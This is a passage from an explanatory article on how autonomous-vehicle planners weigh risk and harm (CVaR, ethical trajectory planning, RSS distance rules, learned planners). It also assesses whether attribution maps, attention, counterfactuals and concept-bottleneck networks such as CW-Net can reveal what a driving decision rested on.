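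A tail average can only include futures the planner has sampled. In the van example at q = 0.02, the pedestrian steps out in 0.4% of futures. A planner that drew 20 futures at random would include that event only about 8% of the time. Otherwise, the worst 5% would be a single harmless future, and holding speed would look free of risk. Planners can sample rare events deliberately, but then they have to correct the weights, and an engineer reading the log would need to know how the weights were corrected.

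The risk tolerance in CVaR sets what share of the worst outcomes goes into the average, but it is easy to misread as the level of risk itself. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2025), which applies CVaR to driving near pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, warns that a 5% risk tolerance does not mean the system is under 5% risk. In the van example, the average always covered the worst 5% of outcomes, while the chance of a collision ranged from 0.4% to 3%.

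Papers also differ in their notation and in how they define CVaR. In *DRCC-LPVMPC*, ε is the share in the tail, so a cautious setting is 0.05. In *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), ε is the confidence level, so the same setting is 0.95. Both that paper and *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* define CVaR as the average of all costs at or above the value at risk. This agrees with the formula above when costs vary smoothly, but may not when there are only a few separate outcomes. When q = 0.02, holding speed has a value at risk of zero, so this definition averages every outcome and gives 0.40, while the formula above gives 8.0. Two companies could therefore report values of "CVaR at 5%" for the same manoeuvre that differ by a factor of 20.

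Demanding zero tail risk at every step can leave the controller with no permitted action, so *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework* also adds a variable for the tail risk the controller accepts at each step. The method penalizes this risk and caps it. Logging the variable would help an investigator see when the car began to accept more risk than its normal limit allowed, and how much more.

Two other planners are distributionally robust, which means they allow for errors in the probabilities by looking for a plan that remains acceptable under the worst of a set of plausible distributions. *DRCC-LPVMPC* adds a safety margin to its CVaR limit, and the margin doubles when the designer halves the risk tolerance. *DRO-EDL-MPC* (2025) combines CVaR with evidential deep learning, in which a network estimates how uncertain its own predictions are. This robustness protects people when perception is poor,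 but it adds another setting to explain. If the car slows beside the van, the reason may be a likely pedestrian or the extra caution its designer added in case the detector is wrong.

### Whose risk counts

In the van example, one number covers harm to everyone, so the planner can't distinguish risk to the pedestrian from risk to its own passengers. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that keeps these risks separate and applies explicit principles for distributing them. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in February 2023.

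The planner generates many candidate trajectories and calculates a risk for every road user on each of them, as collision probability times harm. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on Δv, the change in speed that a collision would force on each party. For party A in a collision with party B,

Δv of A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 m/s and the car's by about 0.5 m/s. A second formula converts this into harm:

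H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The term c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to crash records from the US road safety regulator, using serious injury as the reference. They fitted one set for people inside vehicles and another for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age, gender and property damage, and declined to rank death against a lifelong disability.

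A trajectory's risk to each person is the highest value of probability times harm at any moment along it. The planner compares these risks with a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist is too risky, for example, the car stays behind. Among valid trajectories, which must stay within the limit, the planner picks the one with the best total score for risk, comfort and progress. Only if no valid trajectory exists may it exceed the limit, and it then chooses based on risk alone.

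Four principles make up the risk cost:

- The Bayes principle takes the average risk across all road users, which favours the lowest total.
- The equality principle takes the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- The maximin principle takes the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and raises it to a power γ of at least 1.
- The responsibility principle subtracts part of the risk of people who caused the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. It never subtracts all of it.

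These principles can favour different trajectories. Suppose one trajectory gives a pedestrian a risk of 0.050 and the passenger 0.010, while another gives them 0.035 and 0.030 (these figures are also invented). The Bayes principle favours the first because its average risk is lower, 0.030 against 0.0325. The equality principle favours the second because the difference between the two risks is smaller, 0.005 against 0.040. If the two principles have equal weights, the planner takes the second trajectory and accepts a slightly higher average risk. Under the maximin principle, q would not affect the decision in the van scene. The worst harm is 100 for holding and 20 for slowing, so the planner would slow for any patch that had even the slightest chance of being a pedestrian.

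Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the United States, Europe and China, some recorded and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. The simulated road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so the test left out the responsibility principle. The other principles had equal weights.

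Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the analysis covers the 100 highest values in each group. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner kept the car's own risk close to the selfish planner's level and gave other road users much lower risks, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The simulated crashes only partly confirm this, because the total harm to road users outside the self-driving car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the difference between the risk and crash results to the small number of crashes and to inaccuracies in the risk model. The crash result deserves more weight than they give it, because the risk comparison evaluates the planner on the same quantity that the planner was designed to minimise.

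The paper proposes no particular weights and no value for the maximum acceptable risk, which it leaves to public agreement. Equal weights don't necessarily give the Bayes and maximin terms equal influence. The Bayes term multiplies harm by a small probability and the maximin term doesn't, so their relative influence depends on γ. A harm of 0.5 contributes 0.5 to the maximin term when γ is 1 and about 0.001 when γ is 10. The collision probabilities cover only uncertainty about where other road users will go. They leave out the detector's uncertainty about whether the patch is a pedestrian, which decided the van example.

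Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) published a critical reply, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports their objection that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles may directly oppose each other in some scenarios. The pedestrian and passenger figures show how easily the principles can conflict. A weighted sum always produces an answer, but that answer depends on weights that none of the listed principles determines.

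Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the planner estimates risk only from the self-driving car's point of view. A driver with a self-driving car in the blind spot doesn't know it is there, so a cut-in that the planner rates as safe may be dangerous from that driver's position. They also say the planner ignores differences in how severe a collision is for each side. This criticism seems overstated, since the harm formula gives a pedestrian and a car very different values.

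Their own planner estimates how uncertain each of the other road users is about the car's next move. It can minimise the car's risk, everyone else's, or the average of the two. In 683 simulated scenarios, minimising the average raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%, compared with minimising only the car's risk. At a T-junction, the car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle when minimising only its own risk, but let the vehicle pass when minimising the average. In a representative German survey, Krügel also found people willing to take some risk themselves for the benefit of others.

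These percentages depend heavily on assumptions. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, at three levels, because almost no models of it exist. The other vehicles did not react to the car. The prediction network often produced physically impossible paths with too much confidence, so the researchers had to replace those paths with simple projections of speed and turning rate. Even when it is clear exactly whose risk a planner minimised, its estimates of that risk may be wrong.

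### Distance rules in place of weights

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, propose a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It defines a safe distance for each situation and the response a car must make when the distance becomes unsafe, rather than assigning a cost to a collision. They chose this approach partly because safety is hard to prove by driving. They estimate that showing a rate of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and that any change to the planning software would restart the count.

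For one car following another, the worst case is that the front car brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating, before it reacts. The minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes by at least b_min. The front car brakes by at most b_max. The first three terms add up how far the rear car could travel before it stops, and the last subtracts the front car's stopping distance.

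For two cars travelling at 50 km/h, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s² (values chosen here for illustration), the safe distance is 22.8 metres. It falls to 13.6 metres if the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, and rises to 34.9 metres if b_max is infinite, meaning the front car could stop instantly.

An engineer can check each term of the formula, and an investigator can calculate when the distance became unsafe and whether the car then braked as required. Outsiders can also check the arithmetic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate a distance of 50 centimetres for a pedestrian standing in a residential street, assuming a delay of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², and the formula gives the same result. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, they report roughly 15 metres with the same parameters,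 but the formula gives about 5 metres.

RSS also assigns responsibility for an accident to the road user who failed to make the required response. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if everyone followed the rules, nobody would collide. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed part of this result with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. The proof covers the longitudinal direction, where one car follows another, and assumes RSS's motion model and limits. It doesn't show that real drivers stay within those limits.

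The parameters contain the judgement that other planners express as costs. A higher b_max protects against harder braking but makes cars keep larger gaps, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that an infinite one would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the line between assertive and aggressive driving in RSS depends on what a particular society accepts. A company that sets b_max at 8 m/s² has decided that harder braking is rare enough to disregard, though it never states a probability or how much harm would result if it were wrong.

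In the van scene, RSS's guarantee depends on how fast it assumes a pedestrian might move. RSS does not use q, whether it is 0.02 or 0.10. If the system registers a pedestrian, the car must keep the safe distance. If the van hides the area, the car must allow for someone there, but only for someone whose speed stays within a "reasonable" limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss this case, with a child behind a parked car. A regulator who sets the limit at walking pace lets cars pass the van faster than one who sets it at running pace, but the guarantee does not cover a child who runs out faster than the limit. If the car hit that child, it would still have followed every rule, and "the car complied with RSS" would accurately explain the collision but not why the limit was set at walking pace.

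### Planners with no harm values to read

RSS limits what a planner may do, but the planner must still choose among the permitted actions. In many designs a trained network selects the action, and there may be no explicit penalty for hitting a pedestrian that an engineer could inspect.

In imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce what human drivers did. A common training penalty is the squared distance between the planned path and the recorded one, added up over the next few seconds. This penalty doesn't measure harm. If the human driver passed 1.5 metres from a van, a plan that passes half a metre closer gets the same penalty as one that passes half a metre farther away. The network may still learn to slow beside vans by copying drivers who did. But if those drivers slowed because they knew about a nearby school, the network could copy the braking without learning the reason for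 it.

Adding a risk term does not entirely remove this problem. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* uses an explicit CVaR penalty, but it also compares the planned trajectory with the recorded one during training, so the final behaviour reflects both the penalty and the recorded drivers' habits.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the costs that would explain recorded driving. The result can look like a table of harm values, but many tables can fit the same driving. Suppose a driver in the van example slows at q = 0.10 and holds speed at q = 0.02. If the other costs are as before and the driver minimises expected cost, any cost between 50 and 190 for hitting the pedestrian at full speed explains both choices. The driver's own estimate of q is also unknown. Someone who thinks a pedestrian half as likely and a collision twice as bad would assign holding speed the same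 expected collision cost. If the cost function is a neural network, there may be no table to inspect.

Reinforcement learning does start with written values. The designer defines a reward for each situation and action, and the network learns by trial and error, usually in simulation, to collect as much reward as possible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe rewards that depend on distance to other cars, speed, route and comfort. A designer can add a penalty for collisions, and an auditor can read it. But the trained planner usually works with a learned estimate of long-term reward, called Q, and picks the action for which Q is highest:

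action = the a that maximises Q(situation, a)

Q combines the likelihood and severity of outcomes into one number. A Q of −0.4 for holding speed could mean a 0.4% chance of a penalty of 100, a 4% chance of a penalty of 10, or a certain delay penalised by 0.4. The planner's estimate of Q can also be wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues caution that the chosen type of network may be unable to approximate the true Q well, and that training may fail to find a good approximation even if one exists. The car may then behave as if the penalty were much smaller than the one the designer set. Engineers can estimate the trade-offs a finished planner makes by testing its behaviour, not by reading a value inside it.

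*RiSE-Drive* (2026) restores some readable numbers to an end-to-end model. The model proposes several trajectories, predicts how each would turn out under different future conditions, and gives each outcome a score, where higher is better. It then ranks the trajectories by their average score, the average of their worst scores, and how much their scores vary between futures. For the van scene, an engineer could see that holding speed had the better average score and slowing down had the better worst-case scores, and could tell which of the two decided the ranking. The scores still come from a network, so a low score would not show whether the predicted outcome was an injured pedestrian or a late arrival.

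## Can attribution and counterfactual methods show what a decision rested on?

Suppose the car slows beside the van, and its log records a pedestrian score of 0.3 for the patch. An engineer may want to know which parts of the image produced that score and which made the planner slow down. An attribution map shows how much each part of the input influenced the output, either as a list of scores or, more often, as a heat map over the camera image. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) class both as post hoc methods in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They count attention maps built into a network as intrinsic explanations, but other researchers dispute that classification.

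### Ways to compute a map

The simplest attribution map shows, for each pixel, the rate at which the pedestrian score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. This rate, called the gradient, describes only the effect of tiny changes. When the score is already close to its maximum, the gradient can be near zero even at the pixels that made the score high.

Integrated gradients avoids this problem by starting from a baseline image, often plain black, and fading in the real one:

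attribution of a pixel = (its value − its baseline value) × (average gradient along the way)

Each pixel's attribution is its share of the difference between the score for the real image and the score for the baseline. These shares depend on which baseline is used. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero, so the map can leave out a pedestrian's dark coat.

Grad-CAM works on one of the last layers of an image network, where each cell of a coarse grid summarises a large part of the picture. It weights that layer's features by their gradients and adds them up. This produces a blurred patch of colour over the regions whose features raised the score for one class, such as "pedestrian".

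Other methods need no access to the network's parameters. Occlusion covers one region of an otherwise complete image, runs the network again and records how far the score falls. RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) runs the network many times with different random parts of the image covered, then averages the scores from the runs in which a given region was visible. It therefore measures how much that region helps when other parts of the image are missing too.

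Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the score among regions that jointly affect it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector's pedestrian score is 0.02 with both the patch and the van's edge covered, 0.10 with only the patch visible, 0.06 with only the edge visible, and 0.30 with both visible. In an occlusion test, covering the patch lowers the score by 0.24 and covering the edge lowers it by 0.20, which add up to more than the whole score. The Shapley value averages what each region adds over every order of uncovering them. The patch adds 0.08 if it is uncovered first and 0.24 if it is uncovered second, for an average of 0.16. The edge averages 0.12. Together they account for exactly the rise from 0.02 to 0.30. With 20 regions there are over a million combinations to try, so practical tools approximate the values.

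Attention weights, which already set how much each part of the input counts in the network's next step, are the cheapest of all.

Researchers still use such maps mostly as illustrations. *TuringPAI* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a planned trajectory across seven camera views. A vulnerable road user at the front left is more apparent in one model's map than in the other's, which the paper presents as a qualitative difference. *SparseWAM* (2026) shows attention maps for four scenes, with the weight on traffic lights and vehicles and very little on a large billboard.

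### Randomisation tests

A map that neatly outlines the van and the patch may reflect the photograph more than the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that an edge detector, which is a simple untrained filter, produces images very similar to some attribution maps. They proposed two tests. The first replaces the network's trained parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. The second trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise them. If the map hardly changes in either test, it can't explain what the original network learned.

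Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients to give cleaner pictures, failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every parameter was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible in its maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, so someone looking only at the picture could have taken the map for a legitimate one. But the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost as soon as the randomisation began.

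In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied that the choice of images had skewed the test. When a picture contains one centred object, even a random network may respond mostly to that object, so similar maps from trained and random networks are weak evidence against the method. They built tasks using images of two objects, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only one object determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and marked the right object.

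Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a fault in the test's scoring. A map scores higher the more it changes when the network is randomised, so a map of random dots, which changes every time, scores very well. They also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact, because the lower layers still ignore the same parts of the image. In their own tests, which covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the network's output, guided backpropagation did better than gradients and integrated gradients.

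Neither reply disputes that a map must depend on the network it explains, but both undermine any ranking of methods by how much their maps change when the network is randomised. An engineer can use randomisation to reject a method that plainly ignores the network, but passing the test is only weak evidence in a method's favour.

Whether a saliency method passes a sanity check also depends on the detector. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested four gradient-based methods on three detectors and scored how much the maps changed. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, two scored 5 and two scored 1, partly because a checkerboard pattern appeared whatever the parameters were. The scores are rough because they rest on visual judgements of 15 detections, but a team can't assume that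 a method that works on one detector will work on another.

Methods that first divide the image into superpixels, small patches that follow visible outlines, need particular care. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), maps from two such methods kept a structural similarity of about 0.86 to the original maps after the two networks tested were fully randomised, because the patches came from the image itself.

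Researchers therefore also test faithfulness directly. They delete the highest-ranked regions first and measure how quickly the output changes, or start from a blank or blurred image and add those regions back. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that the results depend on choices such as the size of the regions and what replaces them. If a grey rectangle covers part of a street, for example, the network may react to the rectangle as an odd object. Different explanations can also score similarly well. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), three attribution methods applied to a vehicle-routing network were almost equally faithful by the deletion test but highlighted different kinds of information.

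### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined networks that classify text. For one negative film review, the network placed much of its attention on the word "waste". When the researchers shifted that attention to other words, including "was", the prediction stayed at 0.01, firmly negative. They argued that the original attention weights can't be the reason for a prediction if very different weights produce the same one. Across their tasks, attention in the main type of network also agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting words.

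Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) argue in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this experiment disrupted the network it was meant to examine. A network computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all the others, so weights inserted by hand are not an alternative explanation of what it did. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete networks to give the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, but the attention in these networks differed less from the original than the hand-inserted weights had. They then passed the original and alternative weights to a simpler model that processed each word separately. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternatives. On medical records about anaemia, the two sets did equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter also accepted the finding that attention agrees poorly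 with other measures of importance.

Researchers can find out what a particular driving model's decision rested on by changing the model's input. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, did this with PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a list of objects instead of camera images. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed one object at a time and reran the planner. They counted an object as relevant if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second or the planned path by more than 1.5 metres on average. They then checked whether attention identified the same objects.

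On a straight single-lane road with one relevant object, attention picked out that object 98.3% of the time. With two relevant objects, on multi-lane roads or at intersections, it picked out only about 48% of them. It also often picked out irrelevant objects. Even with the setting that gave the highest precision, a single object picked out on a straight single-lane road was relevant only 27.9% of the time. At one intersection, attention picked out a car ahead that was already leaving and missed the car about to cross the planner's path.

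Removing objects one at a time can miss relevant ones too. If two pedestrians are each reason enough to stop, removing either one doesn't change the decision, so both count as irrelevant. The comparison also doesn't directly test attention over pixels. But it does measure what attention maps are supposed to show, on a planner whose designers had used attention to identify relevant objects.

Some networks do better on such tests. *VLG-Drive* (2026) found that its planner's attention followed the route command. In left turns, 36.9% of attention was on the front-left camera and 23.6% on the front-right. Replacing selected features with an average and recomputing the trajectory confirmed that the planner depended on a small set of cells along the intended path. Outside driving, *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) reports that masking the regions with the most attention cut a model's accuracy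 by 47.3 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for random regions. How well attention shows what a decision rested on therefore varies between networks, and engineers can check it only by intervening in this way.

### Causal confusion

A network may also rely on the wrong cue, and then even a faithful map is easy to misread. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings that show a dashboard light coming on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, so training does little to teach it to respond to pedestrians. When the network drives, the light comes on only if the network brakes, so the light can't prompt it to start braking. The network drives better with the dashboard covered, even though it has less information.

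The proposed remedy is to train a network that can work with different subsets of the possible causes. The right subset is then found by letting the network act or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because the light and the braking coincide in all of them.

An attribution map could expose this fault, since a bright spot on the dashboard during a stop for a pedestrian would look wrong to an engineer. Other false cues do not appear in the camera images. Many planners receive the car's speed as a separate input, and a network that copies human drivers can do well on recordings by continuing whatever the car was already doing. If the recorded driver had begun to slow before the van, such a network would continue to slow. A map over the camera images cannot show the speed signal, but it must still highlight something, and that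 may be the van.

People also infer nonexistent causes from the maps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) studied game-playing networks and changed the score displayed on the screen in several ways. The changes harmed play to different degrees, although the maps looked similar. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that PlanT 2.0's attention favours the vehicle ahead because the planner learned from a rule-based driver that sets its speed by the object directly ahead. If so, the map would reflect a habit from training, even in scenes where that vehicle doesn't affect the plan.

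### From maps to a warning signal

In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) test whether the overall shape of an attribution map indicates that a plan is likely to be bad, instead of reading maps one at a time.

Their method explains the trajectory of an end-to-end model with six cameras. It cuts all six images into superpixels and looks for the set of regions, S, that best accounts for the plan. Two scores guide the search:

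sufficiency = −(distance between the original trajectory and the one planned from S alone)

necessity = distance between the original trajectory and the one planned with S removed

The sufficiency score is highest, at zero, when the chosen regions alone reproduce the plan. The necessity score is high when removing those regions changes the plan a lot. The method uses a weighted sum of the two scores because either can mislead alone. For example, if two signs give the same instruction, each may be sufficient but neither necessary.

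Trying every set of regions would take far too long, so the method first groups neighbouring regions and repeatedly adds the group that improves the combined score most. It then ranks the regions inside each group the same way. Each region's value on the map is the improvement from adding it.

Three statistics summarise how concentrated the attribution is in each map, on the premise that a plan based on very little evidence is fragile. Entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is each pixel's share of the total attribution, is low when a few pixels account for most of it. Spatial variance measures how widely the attribution spreads within each camera's image. The Gini coefficient measures inequality between the six cameras, and is 0 when they all have equal shares of the attribution and 0.83 when one camera has all of it.

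The researchers computed these statistics for three planners on the nuScenes validation recordings. The test was open-loop, meaning that the planner's choices could not alter the recorded data. A "collision" meant that the planned path overlapped an obstacle's labelled position at any point. A simple statistical model then predicted collisions from the three statistics. For comparison, other models used either the number of visible objects, their spread and their balance across cameras, or ten broader facts such as the car's speed and the number of approaching vehicles.

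| Predictors of collision (AUROC) | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three scene-layout controls | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Ten broader controls | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Three statistics from RISE maps | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Three statistics from the new maps | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| New maps plus ten broader controls | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen collision gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe plan. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The statistics did about as well on scenes the researchers had kept out of the fitting, with AUROC values from 0.76 to 0.78. They also had a rank correlation of about 0.30 with trajectory error, the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. Flagging the riskiest-looking 10% of new samples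 caught 40% to 42% of those with the largest errors, about four times as many as flagging at random would catch.

Attribution's advantage over scene layout looks smaller beside the broader controls, which scored about 0.70 on two planners without any attribution. The controls' score of 0.48 on GenAD is suspect, since the car's speed, one of the ten controls, scored 0.65 alone. For trajectory error on UniAD, speed alone had a correlation of 0.40, higher than all three attribution statistics together, though adding them to speed raised the correlation to 0.48. Yang and colleagues connect speed's strong result to earlier criticism that planners can do well on nuScenes tests by extrapolating the car's own motion.

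A method with an AUROC of 0.77 can also raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 plans lead to a collision. A cut-off that catches 70 of them would typically also flag about 30% of the safe plans, or 2,970, so only about one alarm in 43 would be real. That ratio could still help a team choose which recordings to study first, but it would not be good enough for deciding whether a car should brake. The method is also too slow for braking decisions, taking from about 3 minutes per sample on GenAD to 21 minutes on UniAD.

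None of this shows what a decision rested on. The three statistics discard the map's content, so a plan that rests on the child and a plan that rests on the bin can have the same entropy. A correlation of 0.30 corresponds to about 9% of the variation in the ranking of errors and doesn't identify the cause of any single error. Entropy was the strongest statistic for two planners and spatial variance for the third, so there is no general rule that a narrow map means danger. Because the recording doesn't react to the plan, the test can't show whether another driver would have braked in time or whether a plan that differed from the human's was safer. Yang and colleagues say that their figure is not evidence that a planner is safe to deploy.

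### Changing the picture

Counterfactual methods produce an altered version of the input image that changes the model's output, instead of a heat map. STEEX, a method by Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), uses an image generator that builds a street scene from a labelled layout and a code for the appearance of each region. It keeps the layout and searches for a small change in the codes that flips a classifier's output, such as a prediction of whether the car can move forward. The user can limit the search to one kind of region, such as traffic lights, to find out whether a change there is enough to flip the output. Because the layout stays fixed, STEEX can't test what would happen if a pedestrian stood half a metre farther from the kerb. OCTET, by Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), represents a scene as separate objects and can change their positions as well as their appearance.

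For the parked van, a counterfactual method could turn the patch into a clear pedestrian, or move it out from behind the van, until the output changed from "go" to "stop". This is more specific than a heat map, which marks the patch but doesn't show what about it mattered. However, both methods mainly explain classifiers with a few possible answers, and a planner's trajectory has no such obvious point where one answer changes to another.

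The generator can also introduce unintended changes. It has to rebuild the whole photograph before editing it, which may smooth the asphalt or soften the shadow under the van. It has also learned which features usually appear together on streets, so it may brighten the kerb when it adds a person. If the classifier responded to the kerb, an engineer comparing the two pictures would wrongly attribute the response to the added person. Running the classifier on the rebuilt but unedited image is a useful first check, but undoing the visible changes one at a time is a better one.

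A simulator avoids the problem because it can delete one object without changing anything else. Even in a simulator, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez had to allow for noise. Listing the same objects in a different order changed the planned speed, by no more than 2 metres per second in 99% of cases, so they ignored changes smaller than that. A study that uses generated images needs a similar threshold, probably a higher one because the generator adds its own errors.

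### The probability and the harm values

Suppose an engineer applies the best of these methods to the van scene, and the map highlights the van's edge. If the map is faithful, the engineer has learned that the edge influenced the plan, but not how. The edge may have raised the estimated chance of a pedestrian, or the planner may keep a fixed distance from parked vehicles whether or not someone could be behind them.

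The map can't reveal the probability or the harm values either, and neither could a better method of the same kind. Take the planner from the earlier example, with its penalties of 100 and 15 for hitting the pedestrian at full and reduced speed, and a second planner that always halves the probability q and doubles both penalties. Their expected penalties are equal, so they choose the same trajectory for every possible image, including images with parts covered or altered. Occlusion, RISE, Shapley values, the search by Yang and colleagues and counterfactual images all work by changing the image and observing the output. Applied to the trajectory, they must therefore give identical explanations for both planners, even though the first planner's probability of a pedestrian is twice the second's.

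A map of the detector's score doesn't show how the planner weighs its options, so an engineer can learn more by changing q itself. In the example, the planner switches from holding speed to slowing when q passes 0.041. If the engineer also knows the cost of slowing and the chance that a pedestrian steps out, they can use that switching point to calculate the difference between the two penalties, which is 85. This experiment requires a planner whose q engineers can read and adjust, as in some designs that pass their decisions through named concepts, but an end-to-end model may have no such number.

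## Can a planner be built so that its reasons can be read?

Several research groups have built planners that make decisions using named quantities, which engineers can read and adjust. A common method is a concept bottleneck, a layer of a neural network in which each number stands for something a person would recognise, such as "pedestrian ahead". The later layers receive only those numbers. In *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock*, Echterhoff (2024) uses such a layer to predict control commands from driving scenes and claims performance competitive with ordinary, unnamed visual features. The layer also helps show whether a driver is keeping a larger gap because of something on the road or because the driver's preferences have changed.

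Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the robotaxi company Motional have given the idea its most realistic trial by running the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) on a real car. The preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) described the network. *Nature* published a later version with further studies on 2 September 2026.

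### How CW-Net chooses a trajectory

CW-Net sits in the middle of an existing planner. In its main form, the process has four steps:

1. The planner proposes a set of candidate trajectories.
2. Its network condenses the scene and the candidates into long lists of numbers that mean nothing individually.
3. A concept classifier turns those lists into a few named scores, such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle".
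4. The planner's last stage values each candidate from those scores alone, and the planner outputs the best one.

For a trajectory τ in a scene x, this amounts to

value(τ) = g(c₁(x, τ), c₂(x, τ), …)

where each c is a concept score and g is the last stage. Since g has no other input, two candidates with identical concept scores must get the same value, even if one of them brakes far harder. A dashboard shows the concept scores as the car drives.

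An engineer can therefore vary any concept's score the way the van example varied q. For instance, they can raise the "close to cyclist" score step by step, keep the other scores fixed, and record the score at which the planner's choice changes.

For the *Nature* version, the team trained the classifier on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The team also trained CW-Net to copy the existing planner's decisions, so that the extra layer would not make its driving worse. This seems to have worked on average. The preprint reports that driving scores changed by less than 1%, and *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) also reports a difference of less than 1% for the *Nature* version. Tomov is a Motional engineer and one of the paper's senior authors.

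However, a change of less than 1% in the average driving score does not rule out a serious loss of performance in some rare situation, because an average can miss major weaknesses. Tomov describes the planner in these tests as an early experimental one with competitive performance and "notable gaps", one of which was that it did not use information about cyclists.

### Parked cars, a cone and a cyclist

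The researchers studied three situations on the road with a safety driver at the wheel. In the preprint, the test involving parked cars used a parallel variant of CW-Net, in which the network produces concept scores alongside its decision but does not use them to make it. Displaying the scores may still help a driver, but a wrong score would not have changed the car's path, so the test provides no evidence that concepts cause the planner's decisions.

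In another test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle" as the reason, although no stopped vehicle was there. When the researchers took the cone away, the car still stopped. Tomov says that the planner was "hallucinating" a vehicle because of its past training data. The concept score gave the team a better hypothesis than the driver's guess, and they tested it by removing the cone. The score did not identify what in the scene had triggered the phantom vehicle. To find out, an engineer would have to experiment on the input, as attribution methods do.

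In the third test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed low, which made the driver more cautious. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have hit the cyclist, and that a backup braking system had stopped the car.

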